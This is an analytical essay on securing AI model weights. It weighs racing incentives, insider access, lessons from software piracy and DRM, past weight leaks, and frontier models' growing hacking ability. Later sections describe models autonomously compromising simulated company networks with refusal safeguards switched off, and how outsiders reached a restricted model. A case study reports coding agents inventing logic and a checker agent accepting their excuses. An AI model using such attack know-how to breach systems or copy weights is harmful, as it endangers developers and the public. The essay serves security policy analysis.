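Some people think weak security could be useful because it makes winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) less attractive. The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that if the loser can steal AGI, a state gains less from building it first and the loser has less to fear, so better security raises the stakes for both.

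The argument is easy to put in symbols. Say sole possession of the model is worth *W* to a state, being the one without it is worth *L*, and sharing it is worth *S* to each side. If the loser steals the weights with probability *q*, the winner can expect (1 − *q*)*W* + *qS* and the loser (1 − *q*)*L* + *qS*. Winning is better than losing by

(1 − q) × (W − L)

A 50% chance of theft therefore halves the reward for winning, if the theft happens immediately and both sides can then use the model equally well. A winner with more chips, or with six months before the theft, keeps more of the advantage. The writer presents this as one plausible effect and doesn't claim that better security would do more harm than good.

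Jordan, in a post that suggests securing AI labs "could actually make things worse", applies similar reasoning to investment. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would make money from training one, and only philanthropists would pay for AGI. If theft were impossible, whoever got there first could dominate everyone else. Jordan then points out a problem with this argument. States can almost certainly steal models from the leading labs already, and yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. (Jordan also sets misuse aside, and says that people who worry mainly about misuse have a much stronger case for security.)

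One explanation is that spy agencies don't compete for customers, so a company can lose its weights to a foreign state and keep nearly all its sales. A public leak would hurt the company more, but would deter investors only if it were very likely. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $10 billion after running costs if the weights stay private, or $4 billion if they leak. The company still expects a profit unless the chance of a leak is above about 83%.

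The threat of theft therefore does little to slow investment, but an actual theft could speed up the race. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, explains that a larger lead can reduce racing because a country that is well ahead has time to slow down and work on safety when its models become dangerous. A theft takes that time away. The blog AI Lab Watch estimates that AI as useful to a company as having its staff work ten times faster would speed up overall progress about threefold. If a rival stole such a model, a leader that paused for safety tests could soon fall behind.

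A theft might calm a race by showing a rival that the leader's model was less impressive than it had feared. Inspectors who count missiles can have the same effect. But unlike an inspector, a thief keeps a copy of the model and can use it to help develop the next one.

Expecting a theft also gives the owner a reason to act early. If a government thinks there is an even chance of losing exclusive control of its model within a year, waiting that year halves its expected advantage. It may therefore use the model against a rival while it still has sole control. A ruler considering a coup has the same incentive, so the fear of a leak could hasten the coup instead of preventing it.

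### Security that leaves fewer witnesses

Guarding weights well usually means giving fewer people access to them, which gives those people more power over everyone else. In *AI 2027*, the only people who know Agent-2's full abilities are the team that works on it, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and the Chinese spies who have infiltrated the company. The Chinese government therefore knows more about the model than the American public does. Kokotajlo argues in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secrecy makes it more likely that people lose control of AI and that a few of them end up with too much power.

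Suppose each insider has a 1% chance of exposing an abuse of the model and a 0.1% chance of stealing the weights, and that they decide independently. With 20 insiders, there is an 18% chance that somebody exposes the abuse and a 2% chance that somebody steals the weights. With 500 insiders, the chances are 99% and 39%. So cutting the number of insiders from 500 to 20 makes theft much less likely, but it also means an abuse will probably stay secret.

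A company can avoid much of this trade-off by separating knowledge of the model from the ability to copy it. If 500 people can see what the model does and who uses it, but only 20 can reach the file, the same figures give a 99% chance of exposure and a 2% chance of theft. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing information about abilities and uses with a significant number of employees, legislators from all major parties, and independent auditors. They also want secure channels for whistleblowers, who can report abuse without leaking the weights. The separation isn't perfect, because auditors who look for secret loyalties need to examine the model's internals, and each of them is another person a spy could recruit.

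Security rules also have to apply to senior executives, whom Davidson and colleagues consider the most serious threat because they may have, or demand, permission to use versions of the model without guardrails. The remedies include requiring several people to approve such use and logging it. If a chief executive can waive these rules, tighter security leaves fewer people able to see how the model is used but doesn't restrict the chief executive any further.

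Governments face the same problem on a larger scale if they merge their country's AI companies into one national project. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to have fewer security systems to protect and better help from the state. But it would be a more tempting target and might provoke earlier and more serious attacks, so they can't tell whether theft would be less likely overall. They are more confident that power would become more concentrated, because no competitor would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing or a reason to offer the public better access. They guess, though they call this very uncertain, that merging would do more harm than good.

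### Sharing access on purpose

In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez reject the idea that we must choose between a few dominant labs and powerful open models that nobody oversees. Davidson and colleagues propose avoiding both by giving several institutions access to the best models without giving them the weights. How widely to share access depends on what the model can do.

| Ability | Who should have access |
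|---|---|
| Weapons research | A restricted group, with several government bodies overseeing it |
| Hacking | The people who secure critical systems first, and others later |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy and planning | The public where possible, and otherwise at least the developer's staff and board, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

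A leak releases all of a model's abilities together, because one file contains them all. With shared access, the developer can choose which abilities to offer, log what people do, and cut off anyone who misuses the model.

Whoever controls the servers can withdraw shared access. A leader preparing to seize power could lock out the auditors and the opposition, whereas nobody can take back a leaked copy. Davidson and colleagues reply that some arrangements, such as a contract between a company and a government, are hard for one party to cancel alone, and that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. A sudden lockout would also warn everyone who lost access, though the warning would help only if they still had the power to respond.

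The institutions would also need computing power. An opposition party that can ask a model a thousand questions a day is no match for a president who can run a million copies of it, and Davidson and colleagues warn that sharing a model may not be enough if a few people control the chips. If a government already controlled every institution on the list, a leak might be the opposition's only way to get the model, but the opposition would still need chips that the government couldn't seize.

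## What software piracy and copy protection teach about model weights

People who expect model weights to get out eventually often point to music, films and games. Publishers have tried for decades to stop people copying these, yet almost everything they sell is on pirate sites. They see no reason to expect an AI company to do better at protecting a model.

Model weights, like software and films, are easy to copy. But a film studio has to give its file to the same people it wants to stop from copying it, whereas most frontier AI companies can let customers use a model without giving them the weights.

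### Why copy protection is weak by design

Digital rights management (DRM) refers to technical locks on films, songs and programs. The publisher encrypts the work, and the buyer's player or computer unlocks it under the publisher's rules, such as a limit to three particular machines.

Encryption normally protects a message between two people from a third who has no key. With DRM, the publisher has to let the buyer watch the film while trying to stop that same buyer from copying it. To play the film, the buyer's machine has to contain the key and, while the film runs, an unlocked copy. The manufacturer can hide the key deep in the machine, but the owner has the machine at home and can spend as long as they like looking for it.

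Film studios could not reverse the breaking of DVD encryption. Every licensed player contained a key to the encrypted discs. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian fifteen-year-old, and two people he knew only online released DeCSS, a program that decrypted them. A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen in 2003. The studios won an American court order against a magazine that had put the program on its website, but by then copies had spread widely, and some people wore the code on T-shirts. The studios couldn't change the encryption either, because millions of players in people's homes depended on it.

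The designers of the next system, for the HD DVD and Blu-ray discs that came out in 2006, expected someone to break it. If a key became public, they could make later discs that it wouldn't unlock. Early in 2007 hobbyists found a key that worked on all the discs then on sale. The licensing body sent legal demands to websites that displayed it, and users of the news site Digg responded by posting the key so many times that Digg gave up deleting it. Discs with a new key reached the shops that May, but somebody had found that key days earlier. The old key also still unlocked the discs already sold.

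A company that sells a model's answers from its own servers gives customers neither the weights nor a key, so even a patient, well-equipped customer has nothing to take apart. Anyone who wants the weights has to break into the company's network or building, or bribe someone who works there.

### The darknet paper

The best-known case for pessimism about DRM came from inside Microsoft. In 2002 four of its engineers, Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used the word "darknet" for all the ways people share files, from swapping floppy disks to the music service Napster. They predicted that nobody would get rid of it. Their argument needs three assumptions:

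- Some of the people who receive any widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy.
- People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link those people.

On these assumptions copy protection has to be perfect, because one unprotected copy can supply everyone. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002), a comment on the paper, calls this "break once, infringe anywhere". According to Biddle and colleagues, crackers had by then broken every copy-protection system ever deployed for software.

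The assumption about copyable form doesn't fit closed frontier models. By "widely distributed" Biddle and colleagues meant sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, and they explicitly excluded military and industrial secrets from their argument. The weights of a closed model are an industrial secret, held by the developer and perhaps a few cloud companies, all of which know who the others are. People who cite piracy as proof that such weights must leak are therefore applying the argument to a case it excludes.

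Many people would want to copy a frontier model, but fewer could run it. Biddle and colleagues listed "ubiquitous rendering devices" among the things a darknet needs, meaning that everyone already owns something that plays the file. An ordinary computer can play a pirated song, but running a model the size of Kimi K3 takes a server with eight expensive chips. A company could run a leaked model for other people, but Biddle and colleagues observed that corporations mostly try to stay legal. The hardware obstacle will shrink for any fixed level of ability if Toner is right about how quickly that ability becomes available on cheap hardware.

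Connection speed is no longer a problem for anyone who wants to spread a model. In 2002 most people still used 56-kilobit modems, which took about ten minutes to download a four-megabyte song and would have taken more than six years to download Kimi K3. A 100-megabit home connection takes about 31 hours. But the developer controls the connection out of its own servers, and Greenblatt's upload limits would deliberately keep it slow.

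The darknet argument is a good guide to what happens after model weights become public, but it gives much less reason to think that they will become public. Biddle and colleagues also noted that even weak locks would work very well if sharers formed small, isolated groups, and a spy agency that steals a model and keeps it to itself is about as isolated as a group can be.

### What piracy has cost

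The largest estimates of piracy come from the software industry. BSA, a trade group of software companies, estimated in 2018 that 37% of the software on the world's personal computers was unlicensed, with a commercial value of $46.3 billion. By that measure, software companies had lost control of more than a third of installed copies, yet many were very profitable.

Commercial value is a poor measure of lost sales. A student who copies a $2,000 design program would usually have gone without it if copying had been impossible. If one in ten unlicensed users would have paid, the lost sales are $4.6 billion. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed such estimates in 2010 and reported that experts doubted BSA's method, partly because it counted each pirated copy as a lost sale and applied results from surveyed countries to others.

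Many publishers add Denuvo, Austrian anti-tampering software, to their PC games. In early 2016 Kotaku Australia reported that cracking a game, which used to take hours or days, was now taking weeks or months. 3DM, a leading Chinese cracking group, suggested that there might be no free games left to play in two years.

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, examined 86 games with Denuvo released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers rarely disclose sales, so he estimated changes in revenue from the number of new user reviews and, for single-player games, the number of people playing, as KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* explains. He compared cracked games with uncracked games of the same age.

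That comparison depends on crackers not targeting the most popular games first. According to TechSpot, Volckmann found that popularity, price and genre didn't predict how soon a game was cracked. Because the timing looked random, he could treat it somewhat like an experiment, although reviews and player counts are only a proxy for revenue.

Once a game was cracked, it earned about 19% less each week than it otherwise would have, so the effect on total revenue depended on when the crack appeared. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* gives the six-week figure in this table.

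| When the crack appeared | Share of total revenue lost |
|---|---|
| In the first week | About 20% |
| After six weeks | About 5% |
| After twelve weeks or more | Almost none |

A simple formula roughly reproduces these results. Let *d* be the share of later revenue that a crack takes away, and *S*(*t*) the share of the game's total revenue that is still to come when the crack appears at time *t*. Then

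loss = d × S(t)

With *d* at 20%, losing 5% of total revenue to a crack at week six means a quarter of that revenue was still to come. The remaining revenue must therefore have halved about every three weeks. By week twelve only a sixteenth would be left, and a crack then would cost about 1% of the total.

Denuvo's copy protection usually lasted long enough to be useful. Mein-MMO's *20 Percent* reports that three quarters of the games held out for at least about seven weeks and half for at least five months, though three quarters had been cracked after a little over a year. heise online's *Games* quotes Volckmann as seeing little justification for keeping Denuvo on a game for more than three months, because players dislike it and it can cause technical problems.

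Press reports differ on his overall figure. HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money* quotes the study as finding that Denuvo protects a mean of 15% and a median of 20% of total revenue, while heise online applies the same percentages to revenue from the first twelve weeks. The difference hardly matters because games earn so little after twelve weeks.

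Denuvo failed by the standard of the darknet paper, because most of the games it protected ended up on pirate sites. It was still worth buying, because publishers had made most of their money by then. Copy protection can be worth its cost if it outlasts the period when the work is most valuable.

### A six-month model and a twelve-week game

The same formula applies to a model that rivals will soon overtake. Suppose the remaining value of exclusive access to the model halves every two months. A theft six months after release then affects only an eighth of the initial value, so security that holds for six months protects the other seven-eighths.

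But *d* may be far higher for a model than for a game. Most players kept paying after a crack appeared, so publishers lost only a fifth of their revenue. For a state whose advantage depends on a rival not having the model, *d* might be close to 100%. A theft in the first week would then eliminate almost all of that advantage. A theft before release could be worse still, and is a serious possibility for models that a company uses internally for months.

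A leaked model can stay dangerous after its developer stops selling it. Pirates who crack a ten-year-old game harm nobody, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains a threat unless defences have improved in the meantime.

The protected period can also disappear. Volckmann's data end in 2022. In 2026 pirates began using a new kind of bypass to play Denuvo games on the day of release, according to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*. The bypass requires users to turn off some Windows security features, so many preferred conventional cracks by someone known as voices38, who released five in one day that September. The same person took only a month to crack Capcom's new game *Pragmata*, according to InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026).

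Denuvo sued the cracker voices38 over 26 games, and voices38 replied, "Everything will continue as normal" (VGC, *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026). DenuvOwO, a group that made bypasses, responded to the lawsuit by announcing that it was stopping (Sobiraj, *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, 2026).

Over ten years, the head start that publishers could buy grew from days to months and then, for some games, fell back to nothing. 3DM's forecast was badly wrong, and a forecast that Denuvo is finished could be wrong too, since the company can change its software again. An AI company that plans on keeping its weights secret for six months is also predicting how long protection will last, and it has less data to base that prediction on.

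### How software companies took back control

Instead of relying on copy protection, many software companies began keeping the program on their own computers. Salesforce, founded in 1999, let people use its customer database software through a web browser. Someone with a stolen password could use the database until Salesforce closed the account, but couldn't copy the software. Koebler (2026) writes in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that selling "software as a service" in this way has been Silicon Valley's dominant business model for the past decade.

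A server prevents piracy only if it does work that the customer can't do without it. In 2013 Electronic Arts released a version of the city-building game *SimCity* that needed a constant internet connection, and said that its servers handled a significant part of the calculations. Within two weeks a player had shown that the game could run without them, and the company released an offline version the next year. Adobe moved its design programs to subscriptions in 2013, but Photoshop still runs on the customer's computer, so pirates kept cracking it. In both cases the customer already had the program, and the server only added a check that people could bypass.

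*World of Warcraft* was harder to pirate because its shared world ran on the publisher's servers. Fans couldn't copy the server software, so they wrote their own by studying how the game behaved. One free server, Nostalrius, had about 150,000 active players when it closed in 2016 under threat of a lawsuit. Much as these fans imitated the service without its software, a company can distil a rival's model without obtaining its weights.

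Language models suit this arrangement well because nearly all the computation uses the weights, and the customer's device only has to send and display text. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, but in 2020 it kept the weights of the much larger GPT-3 on its own servers and sold access to the model. It gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, most smaller companies would struggle to run such a large model, and it could cut off customers who misused it. The arrangement also protected against piracy, though OpenAI didn't list that as a reason.

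Sharing servers is also cheaper, because a company with thousands of customers can keep its chips busy all day, while a pirate's own server would sit idle much of the time. Biddle and colleagues advised publishers to compete with pirates on convenience and low cost instead of adding more security, because a locked song is less useful than a pirated one. An AI company's honest customers get the more convenient product without the company making any special effort.

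### Models that leave the developer's servers

Some models do end up in customers' hands, and there the history of piracy is a much better guide.

Apple and Google put small language models on phones so that some features work without a connection and private data stays on the device. All three darknet assumptions hold for these models. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues studied 1,468 phone apps that contained machine learning models. 41% of the apps didn't protect their models at all, and simple methods extracted models from 66% of the rest, so models were exposed in about four in five apps. The losses are bearable because a model that fits on a phone has perhaps a thousandth as many parameters as Kimi K3. But a developer should assume that the public has the weights of any model it puts on a phone.

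Models that run on customers' premises are the hardest to protect from copying. Banks, hospitals and armies often can't send their data to someone else's servers, so Google sells its Gemini models on machines installed in the customer's building, some with no internet connection. The customer has both the encrypted weights and the hardware that decrypts them, like someone who owns a DVD and a DVD player.

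Such customers are at least few, and they sign contracts in their own names. Biddle and colleagues also thought that goods sold to corporations were less at risk, because corporations mostly try to obey the law and check their own networks for illegal copies. Their employees may be less careful. In 2024, someone at an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of its models. Confidential computing also protects model weights better than DVD players protected films.

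A customer with a government laboratory might still get the weights out. The physical attacks that Thiergart and colleagues warned about are easier for a customer who owns the machine and can work on it for months in private. Cutting the machine off from the internet protects the customer's data, but it also stops the machine from alerting the developer when someone opens it. A cautious developer would supply only customers it trusted, or hold back its best model until a newer one had replaced it.

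Partner clouds are the case least like software piracy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run Claude for their own customers, are not anonymous buyers, and a partner that let the weights leak would put a very large business at risk. The danger is that each copy exposes the weights to more staff and software.

Fingerprinting, a technique from DRM, may be useful for model weights. A publisher puts a different hidden mark in each copy it sells so that it can trace a pirated copy to its buyer. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that buyers could combine several copies to damage the marks. This is a serious weakness with a million customers, but three partners who hold a model's weights are much less likely to collude. Fingerprints wouldn't undo a leak, but the developer could use them to find where it started, and the prospect of being identified might make partners more careful.

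### Rebuilding programs with AI

Software companies have usually had a second line of defence, which is to keep their source code secret. They sell programs as machine code, which a processor can run but people can barely read. Turning machine code back into readable source code, called decompilation, used to take volunteers years for a single game.

In 2026 AI made decompiling games much faster. "Matching" decompilation means writing source code that compiles to a byte-for-byte copy of the original file, so an AI agent can test its work against the published game for hours without help. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* says this check is as important as the AI, and notes that many of the projects in the news built on five or six years of work by volunteers.

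*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026), which describes three months of using AI agents to rebuild a first-person shooter, shows how much checking their work matters. After one month the agents had decompiled about 80% of the game, and it started and loaded its maps. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some logic and removed other parts as unnecessary. Another agent was supposed to catch such errors, but it tended to accept the excuses in the first agents' comments. Maurice Heumann decided that he needed an automatic pass-or-fail test. By the time Tom's Hardware published *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, which identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from 2009, 83% of its functions matched the original exactly.

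AI models are quickly getting better at reverse engineering. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) cites OpenAI's results on a reverse-engineering test, where GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the challenges at the first attempt and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9%. In October the hobbyist site decomp.dev disabled its public list of projects because, its administrator said, AI had "broken" the community. The site still tracks existing projects and only refuses new ones, according to *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026), although Koebler reported a shutdown.

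Other people have copied programs without the machine code. Koebler describes AI-written clones of Adobe's design programs and Microsoft Office that mostly work. Koebler also describes small game developers who complain of "clean room" copies, made by people who never look at the original code. Moving a program to a server doesn't prevent this, because customers can still see what it does. Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open-source software, told Koebler that the engineers he hears from think software as a service is dying.

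For AI companies, this mainly weakens the secrecy of the code around a model. Someone who steals weights also needs software to run them, and can increasingly have an AI write it. The weights are much harder to rebuild. An outsider who queries a hosted model has no file to compare with and can't test whether any particular one of 2.8 trillion numbers is right. They can use the model's answers only to check whether their copy behaves the same way. Someone imitating a spreadsheet can work through its list of functions one by one, but nobody has a complete list of what a frontier model can do.

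### What would show that the precedent applies

The machines on customers' premises will provide the fairest test. If someone extracts a current model from one of them within its first six months, and the same method works on all the others, the protection will have failed as the DVD's did. If no one extracts a model for a year, the protection will have lasted longer than Denuvo does on most games, and long enough to protect a model that free rivals match in six months.

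Thefts from developers' own servers would bear on the comparison with piracy only if the stolen models regularly turned up on file-sharing sites. The darknet paper doesn't predict such leaks for closely held secrets, so a run of them would suggest that weights are harder to keep secret than the history of piracy implies.

An estimate of how much revenue a leak costs would also help. If the weights of a model still on sale became public, its developer could compare revenue before and after, as Volckmann did with games. A fall of about a fifth would put AI companies in roughly the position of game publishers, who have lived with piracy for decades. A much smaller fall would suggest that most customers can't or won't run a stolen model themselves. Either result would be weak evidence about military power, where one well-equipped thief could matter more than many ordinary pirates.

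## Thefts, leaks and the present state of defence

AI companies have publicly lost control of weights they meant to keep at least three times: NovelAI in 2022, Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. People have also taken technical secrets from OpenAI and Google, and a small group used an Anthropic model without permission. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a spy agency has stolen a leading company's weights, though many people expect it to happen.

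### Three leaks of weights

In October 2022, an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI tools for writing and drawing. It had launched a generator of anime-style pictures three days earlier. Until then only NovelAI had the weights, and subscribers used the generator through its website. The weights and source code soon appeared on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a download that users share with one another. NovelAI had built the generator on Stable Diffusion, a free model, so the leaked version ran on ordinary gaming computers. Hobbyists blended it into their own models, and many popular anime models of the following year descended from it. NovelAI stayed in business and later released better generators.

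Meta's LLaMA was a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. In February 2023 Meta began sending the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted a torrent of all four sizes, roughly 220 gigabytes, on 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but within weeks volunteers had the smaller versions running on laptops. Meta could no longer control who used LLaMA, and two US senators demanded an explanation. The leak didn't reduce Meta's sales, because it wasn't selling the model. In July it published the next version under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

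In January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The copy was compressed and carried a watermark. Mensch didn't demand its removal and only suggested that the uploader credit Mistral. He called it an old model, and Mistral released a better one about four weeks later, so the company probably lost very little.

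LLaMA and Miqu leaked after their developers had sent the files to outsiders, which fits the darknet paper's account of piracy well. Only NovelAI had kept its weights to itself and lost them in a break-in, and its defences were far weaker than a frontier lab's. The files were also small. LLaMA's largest version takes up about 130 gigabytes, less than a tenth the size of Kimi K3. None of the three was the best model of its time, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two weeks after LLaMA leaked.

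### Stolen secrets and unauthorised use

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and copied details about the design of its technology. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that the hacker hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

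Starting in May 2022, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer also known as Leon Ding, pasted text from confidential files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this for about a year, and Google didn't question him until December 2023. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models. Feith says in written testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, that Ding took more than 2,000 pages while secretly building a business in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

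At 100 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages are about 200 megabytes, one seven-thousandth the size of Kimi K3, so an upload limit meant to stop the theft of weights would not have caught Ding. His case supports Brundage's view that ideas are much harder to guard than weights, but it is little evidence of whether he could have taken a model.

In spring 2026 outsiders used Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected companies and nonprofits because it was so good at exploiting software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, traces the access to a worker at an Anthropic contractor, who already had some access to Anthropic's services and guessed the model's online location from the names of earlier models. Those names came from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people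 to give feedback on AI models. Hackers had entered Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, an open-source tool it used.

The group reportedly gave Mythos only simple jobs, such as making websites, to avoid attracting attention. This was unauthorised use, and there is no sign that anyone copied the weights. Anthropic could shut the group out, which it couldn't have done if the group had the weights.

Mercor's own loss may be more relevant to weights. The hackers allegedly took about 4 terabytes, almost three times the size of Kimi K3. If so, a thief can move that much data out of a company with ordinary defences. The size of a weights file protects it only if someone limits or monitors outgoing traffic.

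### How much the lack of a confirmed theft proves

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" as of December 2025. Read literally, that overlooks NovelAI, which confirmed its break-in when it happened. The statement seems right for the leading companies, and no confirmed case appears to have emerged by early December 2026.

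This is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Let *π* be the chance, before considering the lack of news, that somebody has stolen a leading company's weights. Let *d* be the chance that the public would know about it by now. Then

P(theft, given no news) = π(1 − d) ÷ (1 − πd)

Suppose *π* is 30%. If the public would hear about nine thefts in ten, the lack of news brings the chance of a theft down to 4%. If it would hear about only one in ten, the chance is still 28%.

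The lower figure for *d* looks more realistic. A theft becomes public only if the victim notices it and somebody then discloses it. Google took over a year to catch an employee who was uploading files from a company laptop, and Russian hackers who got into Microsoft's corporate email in late November 2023 went undetected until 12 January 2024. A state thief won't disclose the theft, and the victim may want to avoid alarming its customers and investors. OpenAI kept the forum intrusion from the public for more than a year, until a newspaper found out. If victims notice half of all thefts and the public hears about a fifth of those, *d* is 10%.

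Leaks are much harder to miss than thefts. The public knew about LLaMA and Miqu almost at once. Nobody has found a public copy of GPT-4 or Claude, which is good evidence that neither has leaked.

The lack of known leaks so far is only weak evidence about how likely a leak is in future. Since GPT-4 came out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have together gone about 11 company-years without a known leak of their best models. If each company had a 5% risk of a leak each year, the chance of such a record would be 57%. Even with a yearly risk of 24%, the chance would be about one in twenty.

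### How well the laboratories are guarded

Outside estimates put most labs at about level 2 or 3 on RAND's scale, too low to stop a leading state agency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Some developers have promised to secure their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public promise.

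When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. It aimed to stop criminals, corporate spies and most other attackers outside governments. It did not claim to be safe from the most likely thieves of a frontier model, which are states that target the company specifically and sophisticated insiders, meaning people with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights.

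Google DeepMind's framework from the same year used RAND's levels. It recommended SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers, and lower levels for less capable ones. A company that follows such a plan has to recognise a dangerous model in time and have the security ready when it does.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the model had a "Critical" level of hacking ability. By its definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The company said it had expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls to suit such a model. Outsiders can't tell from this description of its efforts which attackers OpenAI could stop.

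Former officials told Congress that the government isn't ready either. On 21 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) held an open hearing as part of a yearlong review of how threats have changed since the attacks of September 2001. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said American counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". He blamed the years when counterterrorism drew resources away from tracking Chinese agents in American companies. The White House has told security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but it hasn't set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it like the one for quantum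 technology.

In testimony for the same committee, Feith argued that labs face states with abilities and intelligence "that no private company can match". He wants the government to share classified warnings with labs and help vet their staff, and the labs to meet serious standards in return. He opened with a scenario of a future war over Taiwan in which China's army uses a stolen frontier model, and said that parts of each of his scenarios had already happened.

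His examples involving the labs, though, were Ding's documents and distillation. The past thefts in Defense One's account of the July hearing mainly involved data on military aircraft. All this is good evidence that China wants American technology and has stolen a great deal of it, but none of it involves stolen weights. Witnesses at an open hearing couldn't have described a classified case, so the lack of an example proves little either way.

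### Attackers with better AI

AI is also getting much better at hacking, which could make weights easier to steal. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that the model tries to take over. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps.

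By November two newer models had beaten a much harder range called Zero Energy, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute had planted no route for the models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

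| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All twelve attempts succeeded, which suggests a true success rate of at least 78% under the test conditions, with 95% confidence. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen on its ranges before.

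The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to hack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A frontier lab would have people and software looking for intruders throughout the 15 hours, and the intruder would then have to get terabytes past any limit on outgoing data. A thief who relies on bribery would also gain little from a model that is better at hacking.

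Models have also improved on other tests, but with less complete success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges involving attacks on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top class, "Elite".

People disagree about whether this progress should have been a surprise. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee in June that the hacking ability of new models followed a long-standing trend. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. But in December, the head of the AI Security Institute said he had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer".

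Both could be right, because steady exponential growth is easy to underestimate. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, that length would nearly triple in the seven months between the two range results. Newer models have since done better than the estimate implied.

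Criminals' use of AI still seems to lag behind what the tests show is possible. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). But it said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that organisations neglecting the basics were most at risk. Its tone had changed a week later, after the Zero Energy results, when Peter Haigh wrote in the agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

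Price will matter once anyone can run such a model without safeguards. RAND's $1,000 budget for an amateur attacker would buy almost six runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost, but for now the attacker would first have to get round the safeguards. If open-weight models stay about six months behind, that obstacle could disappear during 2027. A state that stole a model like this could remove the safeguards immediately and use it to try to steal other labs' weights.

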